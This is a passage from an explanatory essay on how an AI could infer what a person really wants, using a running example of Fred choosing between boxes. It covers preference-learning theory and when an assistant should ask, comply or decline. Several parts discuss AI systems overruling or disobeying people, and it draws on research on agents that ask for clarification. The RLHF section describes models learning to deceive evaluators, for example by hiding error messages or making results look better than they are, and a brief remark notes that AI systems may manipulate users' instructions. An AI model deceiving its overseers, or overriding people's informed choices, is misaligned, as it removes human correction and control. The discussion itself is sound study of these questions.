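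Laidlaw and colleagues suggested treating a conversation as an assistance game, with chat messages as the moves. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) does this. It describes users' aims in ordinary language and has a language model play the user, so the assistant can work out whether a clarifying question is worth asking.

A simulated user is convenient but may be misleading. The Minecraft builders show how far a plausible model of a person can be from real people, and in that case the researchers had recordings to check the model against. If one language model plays the user and a similar one guesses what the user wants, a high score may show only that the two models share the same assumptions about people. Those assumptions could also be right about most people and wrong about Fred, who might be one of the few who want the box.

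Some recent tests examine what people leave unsaid or get wrong. In an example from *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), a person wants block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and block 2 held, but a robot knows only the first of these aims. Language models had to name all three without adding any. A model that names most of them still fails, which seems fair, since a helper who misses one aim may ruin it while serving the others. *XYBench* (2026) covers people who are wrong about how to get what they want.

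*BASIS* (2026) comes closest to the box story. It tests AI agents on requests that rest on incomplete, outdated or incorrect beliefs, where doing exactly what the user asks may not get them what they want. For example, a user might ask an agent to restart a printer that has only run out of paper, which wouldn't fix the problem. The benchmark checks both whether an agent can infer what the user wants and whether it uses that inference, since an AI could calculate a 0.88 probability that Fred wants the diamond and still hand him box A.

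### The aim stays fixed

These methods estimate Fred's utility $U_F$, and some also estimate his beliefs $p_F$. The AI can then replace his beliefs with the true facts $s^*$ and work out which box he would choose. That choice reflects what Fred wants now, with his factual mistakes corrected, which is roughly what Yudkowsky calls a short-distance volition.

These methods don't estimate $U_{F'}$, the utility Fred would have after long reflection. Baker and colleagues let the student's beliefs change as he walks but hold his desires constant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the values in their game "static reward parameters". In the earlier example of the warm coat, the AI could watch today's Fred and learn more and more accurately that he values the diamond at 100 and the coat at 40, but this wouldn't bring it any closer to the 30 and 90 he would settle on after a year of thought.

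Even a model of someone who learns may keep their values fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the preferences of a person who acts badly at first and improves with practice. It proves that some methods work under certain assumptions about how the person learns, and that no such guarantee is possible under others. But the learner in the paper gets better at pursuing one underlying set of preferences. A chess beginner who blunders is already trying to win, and learning from the blunders is different from deciding that chess isn't worth playing.

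An AI could try to go further by modeling how people's values change. It would need evidence about people before and after they reflected, but nobody has yet reflected on most of the questions CEV is meant to answer. The evidence would also include people who had been misled by a persuasive stranger, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine whose changes of mind should count.

An AI can partly get round this problem because people have wishes about their own wishes. If Alice says she would like to stop craving doughnuts, the AI can treat this as evidence about what she wants today, and learn it by the same methods it uses to learn her taste in food. It could then help her avoid the doughnut shop without predicting who she will become. But if she wants to be wiser and doesn't know what a wiser person would eat, the AI can't infer that from her present wishes.

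## Why can words and choices not settle what a person wants?

To infer Fred's aim from his request, an AI must assume something about how his aims lead to his words. The earlier calculation used a 5% chance that Fred, after seeing the diamond go into box B, would ask for box A by mistake. This gave a 0.31 probability that he wanted the diamond. If the chance of that mistake is 50% instead, the probability is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82, and the AI should give him box B.

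Watching Fred for longer may not reveal which figure is right. Suppose he sees the diamond go into B a hundred times and asks for A on fifty of them. He may always want the diamond but choose the wrong box half the time through carelessness, or he may want an empty box half the time and never make a mistake. Both explanations fit the record equally well, and another hundred trials wouldn't separate them. Aims and errors produce behaviour together, and many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour, which is known as the identification problem.

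### Any aim can fit

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a person with a reward function $R$, which gives the value to them of each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The result is a policy $\pi$, a full account of what the person would do in every situation:

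$$p(R)=\pi$$

Even if the AI already knows the whole policy $\pi$, that policy is compatible with any reward function, because one possible planner outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose Fred always asks for the box he thinks the diamond is in. Each row of this table explains everything he does:

| What Fred wants | How he chooses | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Sensibly, given his beliefs | $(p, R)$ |
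| Nothing | By habits that would be the same whatever he wanted | $(p_\pi, 0)$ |
| To do exactly what he does | By taking whatever is most rewarding at that moment | $(p_g, R_\pi)$ |
| Not to do what he does | By taking whatever is least rewarding at that moment | $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ |
| To avoid diamonds | By planning sensibly for the opposite of what he wants | $(-p, -R)$ |

Asking Fred whether he wants the diamond does not settle the question, because his answers are part of his policy. The Fred in the last row, who always defeats his own aims, would also say yes. Asking helps only if the AI assumes that Fred's answers usually match his aims. That assumption seems safe enough for diamonds, but Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that changing the order of questions can change what people report about their own values.

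### Why simplicity doesn't help

The odd rows look contrived, so one might expect a preference for simple explanations to exclude them. Mindermann and Armstrong measure complexity, $K$, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Start with the sensible explanation $(p,R)$. A short extra instruction applies $p$ to $R$ and gives the policy. From the policy, another short instruction builds any of the three middle rows. For each of these, then,

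$$K(\text{odd explanation})\le K(p,R)+c$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra instructions. The same steps work from any explanation that fits, including the simplest, so no explanation can be simpler than the odd ones by more than $c$. The last row needs only two changes of sign. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a Fred who wants diamonds from one who wants to avoid them.

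The size of $c$ depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character. The proof assumes a language without such tricks. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much *more* complex than the odd ones, mainly because it has to specify how strong every bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to get such details right, while the odd ones just copy the behaviour.

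### Better prediction isn't enough

Christiano makes a similar point without the theorem in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The "easy" problem is to work out from the table any reasonable approximation of what the person wants, and he thinks it remains wide open.

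Predicting Fred's choices more accurately doesn't solve this problem. An AI that copied Fred perfectly would end up with an empty box. To do better than Fred, it has to know which parts of his behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of errors "the main affair". Training usually rewards a model for matching the data, and a model of Fred that includes his mistakes matches the data best.

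Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains such as driving, where you can assume that a person wants to get from one place to another and sometimes steers badly. He doubts that anything so simple would work for designing a city or running a company.

### Where could the missing assumptions come from?

People routinely judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree. Nobody seriously thinks, for example, that Fred hates diamonds and consistently acts against his own wishes. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few simple ones, with enough data, would let an AI infer the rest.

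Psychology can suggest some assumptions about how people choose. The model of Alice and the doughnut shop assumed that temptation grows as a reward gets nearer. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) assumes that people plan a little, act, and then plan again, so its system can infer a goal even from actions that fail. But an experiment can't show that people make a certain mistake unless the experimenter already has some idea of what those people were trying to do.

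Human writing may be a richer source. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, recall an old worry that a cleaning robot wouldn't know to throw away stray candy wrappers but keep stray cellphones. Language models can already make this distinction. People have also written a great deal about each other's blunders, and a model trained on that writing will treat a man's request for an empty box as a probable mistake. In practice, this deals with most of the odd rows in the table. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because it relies on an added assumption that what people write about mistakes is a good guide to what they want.

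The assumption is weaker where people disagree. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An AI could learn both kinds of explanation from text without learning which one to apply to Fred.

It could then act only where all the remaining explanations recommend the same thing. If Fred wants either the diamond or box A itself, quietly moving the diamond into A would give him what he wants in either case. But this works only after other assumptions have ruled out enough explanations. If both $R$ and $-R$ remain, anything good under one is bad under the other.

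Hedging has limits too. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem to show that if a person could have any aim, then whatever the AI does, for some aim it will lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy could. Suppose one of the two boxes is worth 100 to Fred and the other nothing, and the AI doesn't know which. Picking either box risks losing the full 100. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 50, and the AI can't guarantee anything lower.

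### An evaluator who never opens the box

The AI may also see things that the person doesn't. Many companies train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of the model's behaviours, a program infers the values that would explain their choices, and the model learns to score well by those values. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) start with an evaluator who sees everything and chooses the better option more reliably when the difference in value is larger. Enough comparisons then determine how much this person values every course of action, up to a constant that doesn't affect which is best.

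Suppose the evaluator sees only closed boxes. A diamond is worth 100 and an empty box is worth 0. The evaluator thinks a polished box probably contains a diamond and a battered one probably doesn't. The AI can also cut a window in the battered box, but this chips the diamond.

| The AI delivers | Evaluator's probability of a diamond | Value to the evaluator | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polished box, empty | 0.9 | 90 | 0 |
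| A battered box with a diamond inside | 0.3 | 30 | 100 |
| The battered box with a window | 1 | 60 | 60 |

Training on this feedback teaches the AI to deliver the polished, empty box. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which an AI gets better feedback by making people overestimate its results. If no polished box is available, the AI learns to cut the window. They call this overjustification, since it sacrifices real value to stop people underestimating it. They prove that if the training picks a policy that isn't truly best, that policy must do at least one of the two, compared with any truly best policy that the training would reject. (The proof assumes that what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees.)

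In their own main example, an AI installs software and can hide the error messages. An evaluator may prefer a clean log to one that shows an error. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a similar case from practice. A simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball, and people watching on video sometimes rewarded it when it was only in front of the ball.

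In these cases, the evaluators want the right thing. The mistake is to treat their feedback as a judgment of what the AI did, when it is a judgment of what they think it did. An AI that knows their beliefs can correct for this. Let $d$ be the value of a diamond and $e$ the value of an empty box. The evaluator's choices reveal that the polished box seems 60 better than the battered one, so

$$(0.9-0.3)(d-e)=60$$

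and a diamond is worth 100 more than an empty box. The AI has learned what the evaluator wants from someone who was wrong about both boxes.

But if the evaluator thinks that every closed box has a 0.5 chance of containing a diamond, the equation becomes $0\times(d-e)=0$, which is true whatever diamonds are worth. Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $G$ be the person's true values for different courses of events. Another set of values $\tilde G$ fits the feedback exactly when

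$$\tilde G=G+G'+c$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is a change that averages out to zero under the person's beliefs, whatever they see. ($G'$ must also be a change that some reward function could produce.) If no such change exists except zero, the feedback settles what the person wants. Otherwise, no amount of it will.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated evaluator in four toy cases. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them, and training that allowed for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback in that case was still ambiguous. The correction was also given the evaluator's exact beliefs. They prove that small errors about those beliefs do little harm, but only where the feedback would settle the answer if the beliefs were known exactly.

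Lang and Forré show how one more observation can help. Suppose someone evaluating computer code misses a security flaw in one program. Their feedback is then consistent with either liking or disliking security flaws. If they also judge a program whose flaw they notice, that resolves the ambiguity, even though they still miss the first flaw. Feedback on a few programs whose flaws the evaluator notices may therefore help the AI interpret feedback on many whose flaws they miss, provided it knows what they believe about those programs. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to estimate such beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

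The evaluator could also ask the AI what is in the box, but this works only if the AI truthfully reports what it knows. Lang and colleagues note that ensuring this is an unsolved problem.

### Preferences made on the spot

So far, Fred has had a definite aim that was hard to find. Christiano suspects that cognitive scientists might one day conclude that the question of what a person wants "wasn't well defined". Experiments on gambling give his suspicion some support.

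Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2. These two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

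Of the 173 students, 127 later put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, so carelessness doesn't explain this. Indifference doesn't explain it either, because students who reversed had rated their original preferences just as strongly as students who didn't. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point.

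Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with 14 men who played the bets for real money and had several chances to reconsider. The men still priced the long shot higher in just over half of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a student who chose the safe bet all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and then 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

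If the student stood by all these answers, someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him exchange it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer and have no bet. So at least one of his answers seems to be a mistake, but unlike Fred, who was wrong about where the diamond was, the student already knew the relevant facts: the odds and the prizes.

Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference* how economists tried hard to make these reversals disappear. David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding with an experiment designed around thirteen possible objections, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. It is unclear whether the participants discovered what they really wanted or learned to give consistent answers.

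A later study traced nearly two-thirds of reversals to "overpricing" of the long shot, meaning that people set a price on the bet but chose that amount of money when offered either one. Slovic warns that the term doesn't imply that choices show people's true preferences. To treat one answer as what the person wants and the other as a mistake, an AI would again need an assumption that the answers don't provide.

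Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, whom Slovic quotes, compare three views of preference to three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, one calls them as they are, and the third says "They ain't nothing till I call them." Tversky and Thaler think the evidence best fits the third, and Slovic agrees that people often construct their preferences while answering. If so, an AI that asks Fred what he wants may help to determine what he wants. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes using this influence as a training method, after experiments in which changing the question shifted people's preferences towards the pattern that the learning program assumed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that if an AI helps to form people's preferences, satisfying them does not prove that it has respected those people.

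None of this casts doubt on Fred's preference for a diamond over an empty box. Slovic applies the idea to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers and surgical treatments, and the experimenters deliberately chose bets of nearly equal value. *Values and preferences: defining preference construction* points out that "constructed" can mean either that a preference changes with the context or that someone works it out at the time. Someone who works out 17 × 23 on the spot isn't making up the answer. Nora, who has never compared a small risk of relapse with the loss of her hearing, may have to work out which she minds more, and the answer could still depend on things she has long cared about.

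An AI could also act only on preferences that stay the same when the question changes. In the first experiment, choices and prices favoured the same bet about 54% of the time. When the answers conflict, the AI could show the person both and let them decide, without claiming to have found a preference they already had.

### Is there a hidden goal?

Leibo and colleagues go further and propose a theory of behaviour without a reward function. In their model, people act as if they were answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do here? The brain completes the pattern, much as a language model continues a text. People still have goals, but these vary with their situation and role. Preferences can also follow from behaviour. Someone who remembers many happy hours listening to Mongolian folk music concludes that they are the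 kind of person who likes it.

In one of their examples, a person's health-conscious side prefers a beach holiday to climbing mountains, their adventurous side prefers mountains to a cultural trip, and their intellectual side prefers the cultural trip to the beach. No utility function can represent this, because it would require

$$U(\text{beach})>U(\text{mountains})>U(\text{culture})>U(\text{beach})$$

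An AI that insisted on finding one would have to treat at least one of these preferences as an error, though each makes sense on its own.

This resembles the second row of Fred's table, in which he wants nothing and just behaves as he does. Mindermann and Armstrong treat that row as an absurdity to exclude, while Leibo and colleagues defend something close to it as psychology. Leibo and colleagues think that theories with reward functions can also account for the facts, but they prefer their own because it is simpler. Their theory is also compatible with the box story, since a man looking for a diamond has a goal for the moment and a helper can serve it. It is a bigger problem for long extrapolations, which need something in Fred that stays the same from one situation to the next.

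Leibo and colleagues also object to looking for a hidden goal that all of humanity shares, and they name CEV as perhaps the purest example. In their view, CEV implies that all moral disagreements come from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would reject. They argue that real societies contain disagreements that no argument would remove, and that norms, courts and legislatures hold those societies together anyway.

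This is a little unfair as a description of CEV. Under Yudkowsky's definition, the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and they may not agree about much. If Leibo and colleagues are right about how deeply people disagree, the AI would find few shared wishes and do very little. That would favour people content with the status quo and leave many of the most serious disputes unsettled, so people would still need courts and legislatures to deal with them.

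## When should an AI comply, correct, ask or decline?

An AI that has a good idea of what Fred wants still has to decide how to respond. Yudkowsky's six responses differ in whether Fred gets the diamond, what he learns, and how much of the decision is left to him.

| Response | Does he get the diamond? | What does he learn? | What can he still choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise him to ask for B | If he takes the advice | Where the helper thinks it is | Either box |
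| Open both boxes | If he wants it | Where it is | Either box |
| Hand him B | Yes | Where it was, once he looks | Nothing, unless he can exchange it |
| Burn box A | If he then takes B | That the helper will destroy things to stop him | B or nothing |
| Move the diamond into A | Yes | That he guessed right, which is false | Either box, but the helper has changed what is in them |
| Let him take A | No | That he was wrong, too late | Either box |

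Opening both boxes does well in every column. Advice does nearly as well, but Fred has to trust it. If the helper gets to keep whichever box Fred leaves, a tip to take B could be a trick, whereas he can see a diamond in an open box for himself. (Advice is better if he wants a surprise.)

Telling Fred that the diamond is in box B also tests the helper's guess about what he wants. If he still wants box A, he probably wants the box itself. A helper who gives him B without telling him finds this out only afterwards, and can't undo the mistake if the helper has already burned Fred's mother's sewing box.

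The secret switch is harder to fault on results, since Fred gets what he wants whether that is the diamond or the box. But he comes away thinking he is good at guessing, and may risk more next time. He may also mind the switch itself. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky argues that people can have preferences about the world as well as about their own state of mind, including a preference to "really steer" their lives instead of only believing that they do.

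Opening the boxes shows Fred that he was wrong without making him lose a diamond. Letting him fail might teach him to be careful, but it makes sense mainly when the box is worth little and he will face more valuable ones later.

### When nobody can tell him

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill says anyone who sees this may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". The man wants to cross the bridge only to reach the other bank, much as Fred wants box A only to get the diamond.

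Mill allows this only when the harm is certain. If there is just a danger of harm, he thinks only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should then warn him and let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

A little algebra shows why certainty matters. Let $r$ be the chance that the bridge collapses, $v$ the value to the man of getting across, and $L$ what he would lose by falling. Crossing is worth it to him when

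$$(1-r)\,v>r\,L$$

If $r=1$, the left side is zero, so no reason to reach the other side justifies stepping onto the bridge. If $r=0.05$, he should cross when $v$ is more than about a nineteenth of $L$. An engineer on the bank may know $r$ better than he does, but doesn't know whether he is crossing to admire the view or to reach a sick child.

The line is less sharp than Mill suggests. If the bridge would collapse 99 times in 100, crossing would justify the risk only if getting across were worth more than 99 times what the man would lose by falling, and a bystander with no time to speak could reasonably assume that it isn't. An AI that knew the man well might also estimate $v$ for less extreme risks. That would weaken Mill's reason for leaving the decision to the man, though the man might still care about making it himself.

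The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes a version in which the bystander can't warn the man about the bridge because the man speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he does know, and wants to die, the soft paternalist must let him go on, while a hard paternalist might still stop him. The soft paternalist uses force to gain time to ask, and an AI could often gain that time more gently, for example by waiting a minute before it hands over the box.

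A language barrier is easier to overcome than a missing concept. An interpreter could explain the bridge in seconds, but nobody could quickly explain an AI's code to Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer. Sometimes the person can't be asked at all. Suppose Nora is under anaesthetic when the surgeon finds a second growth. Unless the growth will kill her before she wakes, the surgeon can close the incision and let her decide. An AI in the same position could similarly look for the action that leaves most of her choices open.

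### What is a question worth?

The AI can usually ask, and has to decide whether the answer is worth the trouble. In the earlier example, the AI gave a probability of 0.88 that Fred wanted the diamond after he asked for box A. If the right box is worth 1 to him and the wrong one 0, handing over B without asking has an expected value of 0.88, and handing over A has an expected value of 0.12. If Fred would truthfully say what he wants, asking ensures that he gets the right box, so it is worth 1 minus the inconvenience of the question. Asking is therefore better than handing over B if that inconvenience is less than 0.12.

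Fred may think it worse to ask for his mother's box and be overruled than to get an empty box through his own mistake. If wrongly overruling him counts as −1, handing over B is worth 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, and asking is better if it reduces the value of the outcome by less than 0.24.

In general, let $p$ be the probability that he wants the diamond, $h$ the harm of wrongly overruling him, and $c$ the cost of asking. Asking is better than overruling him when

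$$c<(1-p)(1+h)$$

An AI has more reason to ask when its doubt, $1-p$, is larger and when wrongly overruling the person would do more harm. These two factors multiply, so even a tiny doubt can justify asking when the harm is great. If wrongly overruling Fred would count as −99, an AI that was 99.9% sure should still ask, as long as asking lowered the value of the outcome by no more than 0.1.

If the AI can't ask, it must either comply and hand over A or overrule Fred and hand over B. At $p=0.88$, overruling him is worse once $h$ is above about 6.3. The AI should then do as Fred said, even though it thinks he is probably making a mistake.

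The AI also has to ask a question that reveals what Fred wants, such as "Do you want the diamond or the box?" Asking "Are you sure you want box A?" wouldn't help, because Fred will say yes whether he wants the sewing box or wrongly thinks the diamond is in A.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* describes an assistant called REVOIR that does this sort of calculation. It predicts the answers a user might give, works out what it would do after each, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. Some earlier systems chose whichever question would most reduce their uncertainty. Such a system might ask Fred where he plans to keep the diamond, even though the answer wouldn't affect which box he should get.

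REVOIR also considers whether the user could correct a mistake afterwards. Suppose exchanging the wrong box costs Fred $k$. If the AI hands over B straight away, he will need to exchange it 12% of the time, for an expected cost of $0.12k$, whereas a question costs $c$ every time. If an exchange costs no more than a question, acting first has the lower expected cost. But this works only when the person notices the mistake and can undo it, and Nora can't get her hearing back once a drug has ruined it.

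The researchers tested REVOIR in a simulated kitchen, with simulated users who had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56–59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked, but only when it had examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it roughly matched that assistant while asking an eleventh as many questions.

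The calculation for Fred assumes that asking him doesn't change what he wants. But an AI might have a reason to influence his answer. As Yudkowsky notes in *User manipulation*, an AI that takes instructions will by default expect to succeed more often if its users give it easier ones.

### Do people and AI agents ask at the right times?

People seem to follow something like this rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 120 people rate how likely they would be to take various actions when, for instance, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Across such scenarios, ratings for asking a clarifying question rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there was any doubt about what to do, but they didn't rise further with more doubt. People were also more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as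 breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, though this effect was smaller.

In another experiment, 125 people chose replies to questions such as "What drinks do you have?" People who couldn't guess what the customer liked were more likely to ask when the list of options was long, but tended to recite the whole list when it was short. Covering every possibility can make a question unnecessary, as opening both boxes does for Fred.

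Tsvilodub and colleagues explain these choices by expected regret, which is how much someone expects to lose by acting now instead of with full information. The same calculation gave 0.12 and 0.24 for Fred's helper. But the participants only imagined these situations, and might ask less often if they were busy or embarrassed.

AI agents appear less sensitive to harm than the rule requires. Under the rule, an agent that could damage a whole system should ask at a level of doubt where one that could damage only a single file should go ahead. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent setups, including versions of Claude Code and Codex, on vague instructions for managing computer systems. It varied the cues about how much damage a mistake could do and found that these had only a weak effect on the agents' behaviour.

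Asking more often wouldn't fix this. An agent that always asked would ask needlessly whenever an instruction was clear. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases, vague and clear. Some other methods asked about as often but were much worse at judging when they needed to. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help either. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as they reasoned more, and their answers didn't consistently improve.

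### Should a robot ever disobey?

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that can't ask questions, in a setting much like an assistance game. In each round, a person orders an action. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person values, then decides whether to obey or do something else. The person sometimes gives the wrong order, but worse mistakes are less likely.

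They define the robot's autonomy advantage as

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\text{value of the robot's action}-\text{value of the person's order}]$$

A robot that always obeys has $\Delta=0$, because it always does what it is told. A robot with a correct model of the person disobeys only when it expects a better result, so on average it does at least as well. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot always obeys only if the person never makes mistakes. If the person does make mistakes, the robot gains by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows an order only when the order is the best action.

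Suppose a woman orders coffee from a machine every morning and presses the wrong button one day in ten. If the machine always obeys, she gets the wrong drink on those days, but a machine that has learned her tastes can catch some of the mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more the machine can eventually help by correcting them, but it also learns more slowly, because her orders are weaker evidence of what she likes.

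These results depend on the model being right, and two of its assumptions don't fit Fred. In the model, a person's values stay fixed, so a new order can't mean that her tastes have changed. Her mistakes are random, whereas Fred may keep asking for the wrong box as long as he holds the same false belief. A robot that treated his mistakes as random might conclude from his repeated requests that he strongly prefers box A.

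The advantage can reverse when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot's model too many features rather than too few.

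For Fred, the missing feature might be sentimental value. If the AI had never considered that he might want box A itself, it would have been more confident, putting the probability that he wanted the diamond at 1 instead of 0.88. The formula would then give asking a value of zero, so the AI would overrule him without checking.

*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* suggests making "do what I mean and check" the central goal of an AI. The AI would then have a reason to consult Fred even when it has no doubts. Someone still has to decide which actions are important enough to check, because checking every action would take too much of Fred's time.

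Milli and colleagues offer another safeguard, a trial period in which the robot always obeys. For each order, the robot finds the values that would best explain that order alone, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action based on those values. With a good model, the actions almost always match. If they often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying after the trial. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the safeguard when the model was missing features, and just as well in the long run when it wasn't.

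Ten rounds of obedience do little harm when the machine makes coffee. Each round in the model is independent, so a bad order can't affect the next one. But if granting a wish kills the person who made it, there is no second round to learn from. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Even today, they wouldn't want complete obedience. A self-driving car should let its owner take over if the car is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

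### Friends and genies

Suppose the AI has told Fred that the diamond is in B, and he understands but still wants A. Yudkowsky says that between human friends, "that settles it". He wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested, though he accepts that society makes exceptions, as with parents and children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Joel Feinberg's soft paternalism sets a similar limit. Under it, you may step in to inform someone whose choice isn't fully voluntary, or to point out a flaw in their reasoning, but if they then choose voluntarily, you must respect the choice.

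Yudkowsky doesn't apply this to genies, which he thinks call for different precautions than humans do. In his example, a genie explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous, Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking back and obey, and the genie then grants the wish. Yudkowsky doesn't think giving Fred such a genie would help him, and considers it morally little better than shooting Fred.

But the two stories differ in whether Fred has listened, as well as in the kind of helper. He has heard the friend's argument but refused to hear the genie's. Suppose a human friend knows that a bottle contains poison, and Fred, who thinks it is gin, shouts at the friend to stop talking and pour. Hardly anyone would say that the friend should pour. Now suppose Nora listens to everything a genie knows about a risky operation, understands it, and still wants to go ahead. If the genie refuses because it would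 weigh the risks differently, that is hard paternalism, as it would be if a human surgeon refused for the same reason.

A friend who stops arguing usually leaves Fred to act for himself, but the genie supplies the means. A human can be in the genie's position too. A pharmacist who explains that a dose is lethal and then hands it over has done more than respect the customer's choice. So Fred's final answer can make it wrong to force something else on him without obliging anyone to carry out his wish. The genie can decline, which leaves Fred no worse off than before he found the bottle.

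A genie should follow the same rule as Fred's friends, and not overrule an informed choice, until people have good evidence that it predicts Fred's wishes better than he does. Yudkowsky distrusts friends' predictions and their urge to interfere. A well-made genie might predict well and have no such urge, and could then safely go further than a friend. But Fred can't see whether his genie is well made, and the robots with missing features show that an AI can confidently overrule someone and be wrong.

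Yudkowsky recommends a more cautious kind of refusal for a young AI that can't work out what people want. It should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. This is sensible when the problem can wait, as it can with Fred's boxes, but it doesn't help a man who is already stepping onto the bridge.

Refusing also becomes more serious as the helper becomes more powerful. If one surgeon turns Nora down, she can look for another. If a single AI runs every hospital and refuses, she can't have the operation, and the AI has overruled her as much as if it had chosen a different treatment.

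## Does a better-informed version of a person speak for that person?

Even if an AI could predict exactly what a wiser Fred would want, Fred could still ask why he should listen to a hypothetical version of himself. In the box case he has a good reason, because the better-informed Fred wants the same diamond and knows where it is. That reason gets weaker as the AI changes more beliefs in its model of Fred.

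### From one belief to a different person

The version of Fred who asks for box B differs from today's Fred in only one belief, but the version who would spare Steve, the man Fred now plans to kill, also has different feelings. In Yudkowsky's story, today's Fred hopes to become "a celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody. The AI predicts that he will one day dismiss such beings as a myth, but that his wish to be free of hatred will keep growing.

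Yudkowsky suspects that if people could routinely edit their own minds, we would treat Fred's regret after losing his hatred much like his regret after opening an empty box. That may be right about hatred. But the same technology could remove Fred's love for his sister, and he might then regret every weekend he had spent with her. Hardly anyone would say he had corrected a mistake. Today's Fred wants to lose his hatred but not his love, so only the first change has his support in advance.

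The hunter-gatherer Fred is even further from the Fred who could specify an AI's code. He would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and he might give up much of what his people believe. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would even recognise the person he would become. He calls a volition long-distance when the present person would find it "blankly incomprehensible" rather than outrageous.

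Fred can check what the AI tells him about box B by looking inside. He can hear the case for sparing Steve and see whether it persuades him, though that may take years. He can only trust what the AI tells him about the code. Yudkowsky can imagine handing the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but he would want "a comprehensible reason".

### Lonnie and the glass of milk

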